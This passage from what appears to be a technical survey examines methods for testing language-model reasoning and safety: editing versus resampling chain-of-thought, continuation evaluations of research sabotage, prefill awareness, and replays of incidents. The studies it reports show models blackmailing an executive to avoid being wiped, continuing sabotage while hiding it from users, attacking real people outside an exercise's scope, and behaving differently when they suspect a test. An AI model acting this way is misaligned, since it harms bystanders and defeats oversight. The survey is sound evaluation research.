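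## Comparing edited reasoning with resampled reasoning

Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes too. This is a causal test, like the activation interventions in the previous section, but it changes tokens instead of activations.

### Tests that cut or alter the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran four such tests on a 175-billion-parameter chat model, using eight multiple-choice benchmarks. In the first, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In the second, they had another model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake, then let the chat model continue from there. In the third, they paraphrased the start of the reasoning, and in the fourth, they replaced all of it with dots.

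Cutting the reasoning short changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three benchmarks of mostly school-level science. On the easiest of these three, the model scored 96% with or without reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't improve accuracy, and paraphrasing it hardly changed accuracy. Lanham and colleagues didn't consider any one test conclusive.

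Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning can make an early step look useless, because a model that has just written a plan can't yet give the answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote for hard math problems. It compared forced answers with answers the model gave after regenerating the rest of its reasoning. Calculations had the largest effect on forced answers, but plans and expressions of uncertainty mattered more when the model regenerated the rest.

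### How models respond to an edit

Suppose the reasoning contains "3 boxes of 4 pens make 12 pens", and a researcher changes 12 to 15. The model may continue with 15, explicitly correct the mistake, or use 12 without comment. If the researcher deletes the sentence instead, the model may recalculate the number in the next line. The final answer changes only when the model continues with 15, even if it relied on the written 12 in its original solution.

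In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) counted these responses in about 21,000 continuations by Gemma 2 9B. The edit led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on grade-school math, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Task difficulty explained far more of the variation than the type of edit did. Among the continuations that recovered, the automatic judge labeled between 4% and 89% as silently ignoring the edit, depending on its instructions.

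Jia and Mu conclude that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks. The data don't fully support this, because a model that can recompute a number after an edit may still have used the written number when it wasn't edited. Interventions on single steps in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) had negative results for a similar reason. The model could recover the right answer from other steps.

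Editing a model's reasoning can also exaggerate how much the model depends on it. In *Why2Speak* (2026), the raw share of changed decisions substantially overestimated this dependence, because disrupting the format also changed the model's behavior. Measured against neutral filler text, the content of the reasoning had a modest effect.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made seven kinds of edits to the reasoning of nine models, using problems that all nine had solved. The models usually still reached the right answer, but some edits more than tripled the length of the reasoning. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy even though it preserved the content, apparently because it removed phrases like "wait" that help a model correct itself. The paraphrases in Lanham and colleagues' test may have done less harm because the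 original reasoning averaged only four sentences.

### Measuring importance by resampling

Resampling replaces a sentence with one the model writes itself. The researcher cuts the reasoning just before the sentence and lets the model continue many times, with each continuation called a rollout. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues used this method in *Thought Branches* (2025) to study a scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that a company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. They tested four reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they collected 20 traces (complete records of the reasoning) that led to blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence.

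Their basic measure, counterfactual importance, comes from *Thought Anchors*. It compares the outcomes when sentence S is present with the outcomes when the model writes something different in its place:

importance(S) = KL [ P(outcome | a different sentence) ‖ P(outcome | S) ]

A sentence counts as different from S if the similarity between their embeddings, vectors that represent meaning, is below the median. Suppose the only outcomes are blackmail and no blackmail, and the blackmail rate is 80% with S and 60% with a different sentence. The importance is then 0.6 · ln(0.6 / 0.8) + 0.4 · ln(0.4 / 0.2), or about 0.10 nats.

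Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, criticize this measure because it has no direction. A sentence that lowers the blackmail rate from 40% to 20% also scores 0.10. The measure is also noisy when the model nearly always writes something similar to S, since few rollouts are left for comparison. They propose using the advantage instead:

advantage(S) = P(outcome | prefix with S) − P(outcome | prefix before S)

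If the model writes something like S half the time in the first example, the blackmail rate before S is 70%, and the advantage is +10 points. But a sentence that the model always writes at that point has an advantage of zero, even if the outcome depends on it. The advantage measures how much more likely the outcome becomes once S appears, while counterfactual importance measures how much that likelihood would differ if the model had written something else.

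Neither measure accounts for a model that restates the idea later. Macar and colleagues therefore measured resilience, the number of rounds of resampling an idea survives. They resampled from the sentence onward and found the most similar sentence in the new text. If it was similar enough, they resampled again from there, and repeated this until the idea no longer appeared. A stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses the same formula but compares S only with rollouts in which nothing similar appears at any later point.

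### Statements about self-preservation

Macar and colleagues found that sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" had little effect on the blackmail, even though they seem to explain it. These sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats, which would be a change of about 2 to 4 percentage points if there were two equally likely outcomes. Two sets of 100 rollouts from the same distribution would typically differ by about 0.01 nats by chance, unless nearly all the rollouts had the same outcome. The result is therefore consistent with no effect.

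Sentences that formed a plan had higher importance, but this may be partly due to how importance is measured. A rollout that never again mentions a plan to threaten Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat. This concern doesn't apply to sentences about self-preservation, since a model can easily threaten Kyle without mentioning its survival.

The experiment by Macar and colleagues is evidence that the model's written statements about self-preservation don't cause the blackmail. The researchers don't conclude that self-preservation plays no role. The emails about the wipe stay in the prompt, so a model could act on them without stating a goal, and its activations might represent a goal that it doesn't write down.

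### Inserted sentences compared with resampled ones

Macar and colleagues also tried to discourage blackmail by adding sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, suggested an alternative or otherwise interrupted the plan. They did the same in a whistleblowing scenario. Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different context. For comparison, they sampled next sentences from the model at the same position and kept those with the intended meaning. They tested the five most important positions in each trace.

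The handwritten and borrowed sentences mostly had little effect on the outcome. The resampled sentences had larger effects in a more consistent direction, and for some targets they reduced the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing by as much as 100%. The pattern was similar at random positions.

The researchers also classified the immediate effect of each sentence, using the 128 characters before and after it. The table includes a third test, on math problems. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

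| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shift | Math: no effect | Math: plan shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
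| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In slides from 2026, Macar and colleagues suggest that off-policy text triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites it. The "no effect" figures for blackmail and whistleblowing fit this explanation. But in the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences shifted the plan only about 3 to 5 points more often than the others, which seems too little to explain a large difference in outcomes. One reason for this mismatch may be that "plan shift" includes changes that don't make the plan harmless. For example, after the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model considered exposing Kyle's behavior to others so that they would remove him.

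In math, resampled sentences were the kind that most often had no effect, and handwritten ones most often shifted the plan. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. But on a separate scale from 0 to 5, resampled sentences had the largest average local effect, 3.84 compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others. The advantage of resampling therefore depends on the task and the measure.

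### Why the words matter more than their source

Because a transformer's output depends only on the tokens, a resampled sentence would have the same effect if a researcher typed it at the same position. The difference between the groups must therefore come from the words or their positions.

The resampled sentences differed in wording from those taken from another model. In the paper's examples, one resampled expression of doubt is "However, that's speculative", which rejects the idea that Kyle's lover might have the passcode. One taken from another model is "But I'm not sure", which doesn't specify what is in doubt. Resampled sentences may work better because they are more specific. If so, a person who read the reasoning carefully might write equally effective ones.

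The treatments may also have differed in other ways. Macar and colleagues describe "inserting" the off-policy sentences but sampling "replacements" for the on-policy ones. If the resampled sentences replaced the original sentence while the off-policy ones were added alongside it, part of the resampled sentences' effect came from removing an important step. Resampling can also produce doubt only at positions where the model sometimes expresses it, and the model may be easier to dissuade there.

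Macar and colleagues tested whether unlikely wording explains the weaker effects. They gave an AI agent access to token probabilities so it could write more likely insertions, but these were still less effective than resampled sentences. They conclude that matching the model's distribution matters more than token probability alone. However, the agent's sentences may have differed in content from the resampled ones. A better test would replace each resampled sentence with a paraphrase that keeps its specific content. If the paraphrases worked as well as the originals, content would be the better explanation.

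Text that a model would almost never write can also have large effects. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four models state their confidence after each step of a math problem. At their first mistake, their average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%. Changing the rating there to 10% led the models to later correct 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more of these mistakes than a 95% rating in the same format did. On correct steps, the 10% rating led the models to solve up to 22.8 points fewer of the problems.

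Resampling would rarely have produced such a low rating. Theron's result is therefore useful for designing an outside monitor that inserts warnings, but it doesn't describe how these models normally correct themselves.

Longer insertions can have an even larger effect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) paired the prompt for one decision with reasoning from another, then forced the model to choose an action. When 90% of the other reasoning was included, the model's top choice matched that reasoning in 68.9% of the pairs where the two decisions had led to different actions. The forced choice prevented the model from generating further reasoning that might have corrected the mismatch.

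Edits are the right test when the deployed model will receive text from elsewhere. Jia and Mu mention tool outputs, retrieved documents and reasoning from other agents as examples. (A later section covers whether models can detect tampered reasoning.)

### Moving hinted reasoning to a prompt without the hint

A hint can change a model's answer even if the model's reasoning never mentions it. Macar and colleagues used transplants to find out how. They gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they chose one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

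They then removed the hint from the prompt and sampled 100 continuations from the first sentence of the trace, 100 from the first two sentences, and so on. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually as they supplied more sentences. The word "Wait" was 30% less common in reasoning with a hint than in reasoning without one. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", meaning the hint slightly biases many steps.

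A replication, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, transplanted the same traces into two smaller models. As a control, it also transplanted traces that the 14B model had written without a hint and that reached the correct answer.

| Model receiving the trace | Hinted answer, before and after a hinted trace | Correct answer, before and after a correct trace |
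|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 30% → 93% | 33% → 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30% → 77% | 36% → 84% |

The models followed correct reasoning about as much as biased reasoning. Any reasoning that leads to an answer may therefore produce a gradual rise, especially since the last sentences often state the answer. When Qwen3 resisted a trace, it usually already favored a different answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The replication also found that the original data included duplicates and had only 38 distinct questions. Isolating the effect of the hint would also require unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answers.

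A hint may have a different effect while it remains in the prompt. Du and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B on moral judgments with and without a hint. Without the hint, 58% of responses had at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. With it, 15% did, which suggests that the hint often settled the answer before the reasoning began.

### A procedure for resampling reasoning

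1. **Choose where to cut.** Sample traces in the deployment setup and include ones that don't end in the behavior under study. Macar and colleagues' blackmail traces all ended in blackmail, so they can't show what usually happens in the scenario. Choose positions by a fixed rule, or scan many positions with a few rollouts each and then use new rollouts to measure the most promising ones.

2. **Sample candidate sentences.** At each cut, have the model write the next sentence many times. If 4% of its sentences express doubt, finding 20 such sentences takes about 500 samples. At 29 tokens per sentence, the average in *Thought Anchors*, that is only about 15,000 tokens.

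3. **Filter by meaning.** Embeddings can make a first selection, but they may confuse "I'm sure" with "I'm not sure", so someone should check the sentences without knowing the outcomes. Keep some sentences from the same position that don't express doubt as a control. If none of 500 candidates qualifies, the model writes such a sentence there less than about 0.6% of the time, with 95% confidence. An edit can then show only how the model responds to outside text.

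4. **Generate the rollouts.** Let the model finish from each selected sentence, and compare the outcomes with those after the control sentences and after the original one. With 100 rollouts per group and rates near 50%, the margin of error for a difference is about 14 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 770 per group. Use many different sentences, because rollouts from a single sentence can't show whether its effect comes from the doubt or from some other detail.

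5. **Check whether the original idea reappears.** Report the effect over all rollouts first, since it includes the model's tendency to restate an idea. Then report the rollouts in which the idea never returns. These are a selected group, and may differ from the others for reasons unrelated to the removed sentence.

6. **Count the cost.** Responses in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Generating 100 rollouts for every sentence would take 14,400 rollouts, or about 30 million tokens per trace if each one regenerates half the response on average. Testing five positions takes 500 rollouts and about 1 million tokens.

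To measure the effect of a type of sentence, a researcher can spread the rollouts over many traces. In a study of how Qwen3-8B evaluates résumés, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled once from each sentence, and averaged the effects of similar sentences. For one résumé, sentences like "But the question is whether to interview" raised the chance of an interview by an average of 4.9 percentage points. This method can detect small average effects, but not the effect of a particular sentence in a particular trace.

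## Judging safety tests that begin from a scripted history

The blackmail traces in the previous section came from the models under study, but an evaluator studying rarer misbehavior may have no such traces. If a model started to sabotage one task in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and about a million runs to collect 100 cases.

In a continuation evaluation, the evaluator supplies a history in which the model appears to have already begun misbehaving, then counts how often it continues. Every run starts in the situation of interest, so the evaluator doesn't have to wait for it to arise. But, as the first section noted, the resulting rate doesn't show how often the model would get into that situation by itself.

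### A test of sabotage in safety research

In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested four Claude models as research agents inside an AI company. The 297 scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, its method, and whether it threatened the model's continued operation. The tests build on Petri, an open-source tool in which a second language model simulates the environment, including the output of the agent's tools.

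In the unprompted test, the agent started each task from the beginning. For the continuation test, a separate model generated realistic sabotage attempts, and the researchers cut these off at various points. The agent then received everything before the cut, presented as its own earlier work.

| Model | Unprompted sabotage | Active continuation | Continuations where reasoning and output disagreed |
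|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | None | 7% | 65% |
| Opus 4.6 | None | 3% | 5–8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | None | 4% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.7 (pre-release) | None | 0% | |

The last column covers cases in which the inherited history included reasoning about sabotage and the agent continued it. In 65% of these cases, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work to the user as benign. If 1,000 such histories led to 70 continuations, about 45 would be disguised. UK AISI is uncertain about the cause. The agent might be copying concealment from the history, but copying alone wouldn't explain why the other models concealed their reasoning so much less often.

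The differences between the models' continuation rates are less certain. If each rate came from 297 independent histories, the gap between 7% and 3% would be a little over two standard errors, and the 0% would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1%. But histories cut from the same sabotage attempt aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

UK AISI regards the continuation test as less direct evidence than the unprompted one, because a model may never encounter the test's contexts in the real world. It gives two reasons for running the test anyway. First, when several models work on the same research, one may inherit a task that another has begun to sabotage, and it should detect and correct the problem. Second, models that continue sabotage may also be more likely to start it in situations the unprompted test doesn't cover, although UK AISI says this relationship is unclear.

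The first reason is stronger, because in a handoff the agent would receive a history written by another model. If one handoff in 1,000 contained sabotage that another model had begun, and the scripted histories resembled these handoffs, Mythos Preview would actively continue sabotage in about 7 of every 100,000 handoffs. The second reason is a hypothesis about how two rates vary together across models, so it needs evidence from both kinds of test.

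### The chance of reaching a state and the chance of continuing

For a model working alone, the chance of sustained sabotage is a product:

P(starts and continues) = P(starts) × P(continues | has started)

If each of the 297 scenarios were one independent trial, finding no sabotage would put the 95% upper bound on the first factor at about 1%, by the 3/n rule used earlier for leaks. Multiplying that by Mythos Preview's 7% continuation rate gives about 0.07%.

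The risk in deployment could be higher than this figure, because the 7% describes what Mythos Preview does after another model has started the sabotage. If Mythos Preview had started the sabotage itself, whatever led it to do so would probably still be in its context, and it might continue nearly every time. The product would then be close to 1% instead of 0.07%. Without evidence of how often the model continues sabotage it began itself, the evaluator should leave out the 7% and report the 1%.

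Even the 1% applies only to tasks like the ones tested. UK AISI chose the scenarios rather than sampling them at random from real research work, so most of the sabotage in deployment could come from a kind of task missing from the suite.

The figure of 297 is the number of scenarios, not runs. Running each scenario five times would give 1,485 runs, and the bound would fall to 0.2% if all of them were independent. If every run of a scenario turned out the same way, the extra runs would add nothing and the bound would stay at 1%. An evaluator who doesn't know how strongly repeated runs agree should calculate the bound from the number of scenarios.

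A count of zero also depends on the graders. UK AISI used language models as graders to flag possible sabotage, and human reviewers attributed the flagged cases to grading errors. Reviewing flagged cases removes false alarms but can't recover sabotage that the graders missed. If the graders caught only half of the sabotage, the bound would double to 2%.

Finally, the models may have behaved better because they recognized the scenarios as possible tests. All four could reliably distinguish the scenarios from deployment data when asked to. Kirk and colleagues also found that the pre-release Opus 4.7 mentioned the possibility of a test notably often unprompted, so test awareness could partly explain its 0%.

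More realistic software may not solve the problem. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested an earlier version of the method on older models. When they ran ordinary coding tasks through their simulated environment, the models could barely distinguish the results from real use, and the best reached only 62% accuracy. The models still identified the sabotage scenarios as tests much more easily. The tasks themselves must have given the test away, perhaps because models rarely receive such sensitive work in practice. (The next section covers how often models suspect a test when the conversation comes from real users.)

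### Whether models notice inserted text

Another risk is that the model may recognize that it didn't write the scripted history. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* using harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They used harmless questions because a model may reject a misaligned prefill because of its content, without recognizing that someone else wrote it.

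They started with 1,527 questions, asked each model seven versions of every question, and kept only the ones it always answered the same way. They then inserted text that argued for one of the two options. It went into the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or an earlier turn of the conversation. Two measurements followed:

- **Detection:** the model correctly answers "not me" when asked whether it wrote the earlier text.
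- **Resistance:** the model's final choice goes against the inserted text, whether or not it comments on the insertion.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preference, depending on their position, and never disowned unaltered text. These are low estimates, because the model had to answer without reasoning first. With the most effective prompting, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning. Warning models beforehand about possible insertions also raised detection, but they then disowned more of their own text.

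Detection and resistance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08 across all models and conditions. For Opus 4.5, they came apart in about a third of cases or more:

| Location of the inserted text | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Whether a model resisted the inserted text depended mainly on what the text said. The odds of resisting were between 6.5 and 32 times as high when the text opposed the model's preference as when it agreed. Style had more influence on whether the model detected the insertion. When Wang and colleagues had a different model reword the inserted reasoning, Claude models detected it much more often but didn't consistently resist it more. An evaluator therefore can't find the unaffected runs by asking the model whether it noticed anything.

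### Why 88% disavowal is hard to interpret

Wang and colleagues also tested histories of seriously misaligned actions, which are closer to what safety evaluators use. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them when asked after continuing them. This high rate may not reflect strong awareness, because the test had no control. The researchers couldn't easily get the model to write such histories itself.

Suppose the model would also disown 80% of the misaligned text it had actually written. It would be right about 88% of the inserted histories and 20% of its own, an average of 54%, which is barely better than guessing. The 88% would mostly reflect the model's tendency to disown bad behavior.

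Results on harmless tasks make this a serious possibility. On SWE-bench, a set of software problems, some models claimed successful attempts as their own more often than failed ones. Opus 4.6 said that almost none of the attempts were its own, and was wrong about most of the successful ones it had made.

Some of the cues came from the testing software. When the evaluation framework Inspect reloaded saved messages, it added tags to those written by GPT-5.2. The tags were visible only in the raw requests sent to the model's server, so an evaluator who read only the displayed conversation would have missed them. Opus 4.5's responses cited the tags as a reason for its verdict, and removing them substantially changed how often it classified the text as not its own.

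Models rarely mention that a history was scripted unless someone asks. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced assistant turns in ordinary conversations and told 14 models to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 commented on the replacement. Kirk and colleagues found low prefill awareness in all four models in their sabotage test. This doesn't contradict the 88%, because the models and histories were different.

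### Which way each effect biases the result

Who wrote the tokens makes no difference in itself, so a scripted history is misleading only where it differs from the histories the model would produce. An evaluator might use the continuation rate to estimate how often a model would continue misbehavior it had started in deployment. The table shows the likely direction of the error in that estimate.

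| What happens in the test | Likely error in the estimate |
|---|---|
| The model suspects an alignment test and behaves well | Too low |
| The model identifies the text as foreign and abandons the plan | Too low |
| The text opposes the model's usual preferences, and it returns to them without noticing the insertion | Too low, if its own misbehavior would come from different preferences |
| The model identifies the text as foreign but plays along, as if in a story | Too high |
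| The model correctly states that the environment is simulated, so its actions can't hurt anyone | Too high |
| The history has already overcome obstacles that would normally stop the model | Too high, if obstacles would also stop it partway in deployment |

These errors can cancel out, so a moderate continuation rate doesn't show that they are small. Hidden tags and odd wording could raise or lower the rate, depending on how the model responds to them.

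### Replaying an incident

Evaluators can avoid most foreign text if the model has already misbehaved in a real run. In July 2026, UK AISI gave models a cybersecurity exercise with access to the live internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

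Nobody scripted the misbehavior in those nine runs, so they give a direct estimate of how often Mythos 5 reaches such a state in this exercise. The rate is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. It comes from one exercise in which UK AISI had disabled some safeguards, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use.

In the most severe run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, it described the maintainer as a simulated "persona". UK AISI announced an investigation into why this happened in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

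Long agent runs often exceed the amount of text a model can process, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary the model writes, a step called compaction. The researchers compacted the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another model simulated its tools.

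With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples. The researchers also asked it about the situation in separate copies of the run, and with about four or more additions it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with an interval of about 4% to 30%).

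The researchers edited every version of the model's original summary, including the one with no additions, to replace words such as "persona" and "sim" with accurate descriptions. The experiment therefore has no unedited baseline. The edited summaries also combine an advanced attack plan with 16 facts that count against it. If Mythos 5 had learned those facts early in the run, it might never have made the plan. The result shows that the model keeps to an existing plan despite contrary information, but not how often it would make the plan if it had that information from the start.

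### One model's history in another model's context

Järviniemi and colleagues also gave the edited summaries to other models. For these models, the test is an ordinary continuation evaluation with a history they did not write. Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three other Claude models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) frequently continued the attack, even in versions where they answered that it would harm real people.

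A second experiment shows that the first reveals little about what the models start on their own. It placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts at the exercise, and the model had to decide for itself whether to attack an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
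| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

GPT-5.5 frequently continued attacks that Mythos 5 had begun, but delivered none in 500 runs of its own. Some of this difference comes from the definitions, because the replay also counted preparing an attack as continuing it. Practical barriers may explain more of it. When GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack in the simulated exercises, it mostly cited such barriers in its reasoning, such as being unable to create an account. Mythos 5 had already overcome many of them in the history that GPT-5.5 was given. A model can therefore continue attacks often but rarely start them because it lacks the skill or persistence to get that far on its own. The starting rate could rise in a more capable model or an easier environment.

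Opus 5 differs in this respect. When it didn't continue the attack it inherited, its reasoning mostly described the attack as out of scope or harmful, though it often did continue.

Some models suspected that the scenario wasn't real, which complicates the comparison. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognizing tests. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate could be an overestimate for real systems.

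A model calling its environment a simulation is not enough reason to ignore its attack. Mythos 5 called its environment a simulation while attacking a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Momentum in a replayed history

Anthropic carried out similar experiments on incidents from its own cybersecurity tests, in which a configuration error had given models internet access. In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026), the company replayed a run where Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. At several points near harmful actions, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They varied the number of model turns between the reminder and the next action.

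| Turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, meaning that a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction. But the turns after the reminder apparently came from the original run, which had no reminder. When three turns follow the reminder, the history therefore shows a model that has ignored the instruction three times. Mythos 5 would rarely produce such a history itself, since it stops 90% of the time when the reminder has just appeared.

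If the rates in the table also held for runs that continued naturally, 10% of runs would continue past the reminder, 45% of those would continue at the next turn, 55% of the remaining runs at the third, and 60% of what was left at the fourth. Only about 1.5% of all runs (0.10 × 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.60) would still be going after the fourth decision. The 40% applies to runs that have already ignored an instruction, so it doesn't mean that a reminder fails 60% of the time.

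The same assessment found that stronger evidence that the internet was real could change what the model wrote without changing what it did. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, adding such evidence raised the share of replays in which it noted that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative. A continuation test should therefore grade the model's actions rather than whether it acknowledges harm.

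### What the edit itself does

Another of Anthropic's incidents shows why an edited replay needs a neutral control. An internal research model had been attacking strangers' systems and stopped after it recognized the name of a real company. When the researchers resampled from that point, the model de-escalated within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so the original outcome was probably lucky.

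The researchers then inserted one of three statements at the start of the model's reasoning:

| Inserted reasoning | De-escalation within ten actions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% |
| A neutral statement | 14% |
| The environment is simulated | 0% |
| The environment is real | 100% |

The neutral statement raised the rate by 8.5 points, so inserting text may have an effect of its own. The fair baseline for the last row is therefore 14%, which leaves a rise of 86 points from the statement's content. The correction is minor here, but without the control, an edit that raised the rate from 5.5% to 15% would look effective even though it raised the rate only one point more than the neutral statement did.

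We also can't tell from the 5.5% how long the attack would have lasted. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. If the model was committed to the same false belief in every replay that continued, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, and could find out only by running longer replays.

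Like the blackmail traces, incident transcripts are a selected sample, so misbehavior rates measured by continuing them can't be taken as the rates for typical runs. Anthropic notes that harmful actions already in the transcript may cause some of the misbehavior in its replays, so it also built a full simulation of an exercise that couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of those runs, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

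### Checks for a continuation test

The evaluator should first decide which outcomes to count, and report a separate rate for each. A model that doesn't actively continue sabotage may report it, quietly repair it, or carry on with the task without noticing. In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, models that stopped attacking usually left the earlier malicious actions in place. A 7% continuation rate therefore doesn't mean the model corrected the problem in the other 93% of cases.

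Before the main test, the evaluator should compare the raw inputs of a scripted run and a genuine one, including tags, tool formats and the placement of reasoning. The model could use any systematic difference to tell that the history is scripted. Matching the model's style can also help. Wang and colleagues found that models detected inserted text less often when its writer had imitated examples of their own responses. This may leave resistance unchanged, so the evaluator should measure both detection and resistance.

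Useful controls include an unedited replay, a replay with a neutral edit, and a history by the same writer that contains honest mistakes instead of sabotage. If the model corrects honest mistakes as often as sabotage, its good behavior may come from general error checking. The model itself should generate some of the misaligned histories where possible, and any pressure or incentives used to elicit them should stay in the context, as with elicited lies.

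The evaluator should record the model's behavior first, then use a separate copy of the run to ask whether it wrote the earlier text or thinks it is being tested. The evaluator should also ask the same questions about text the model did write, and report how often it denies writing it. Removing every run in which the model says it suspects a test doesn't give an unbiased rate for the rest, because a model may suspect a test without saying so, and the remaining runs may be those with less obvious misbehavior.

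To estimate the starting rate, the evaluator needs to run the model separately from the beginning of the task and report the numbers of scenarios and runs. If the full misbehavior is too rare to observe, the evaluator can divide the path to it into stages. In the simulated exercises of Järviniemi and colleagues, for example, models typically went through five stages, from investigating an outsider to attempting to deliver malicious code. The evaluator runs the model from the start, saves the histories that reach the first stage, and generates many continuations from those. The continuations that reach the second stage become the starting points for the next round.

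Suppose 10% of runs reach the first stage, 5% of continuations from there reach the second, and 20% of continuations from there end in the harmful action. The overall rate is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.1%. With 1,000 runs in each round, the evaluator would see about 200 harmful outcomes in the last round. If all 3,000 runs started from the beginning, they would produce about three.

This product is a valid estimate, unlike the 0.07%, because every round starts from histories that the model reached by itself. It applies only to the tasks and settings tested, and it can be unstable if a few unusual histories lead to most of the later successes. The evaluator should therefore save many different histories at each stage and repeat the whole procedure. If no run reaches the first stage, a scripted history can still show what the model would do there, but the runs give only an upper bound on how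 often the model gets there by itself.

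## Forecasting deployment from replayed conversations

A developer about to replace one chatbot model with another can take its prefixes from records of what people have been asking the current one, instead of scripting them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used such records at OpenAI to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

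### How the method works

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model generate the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
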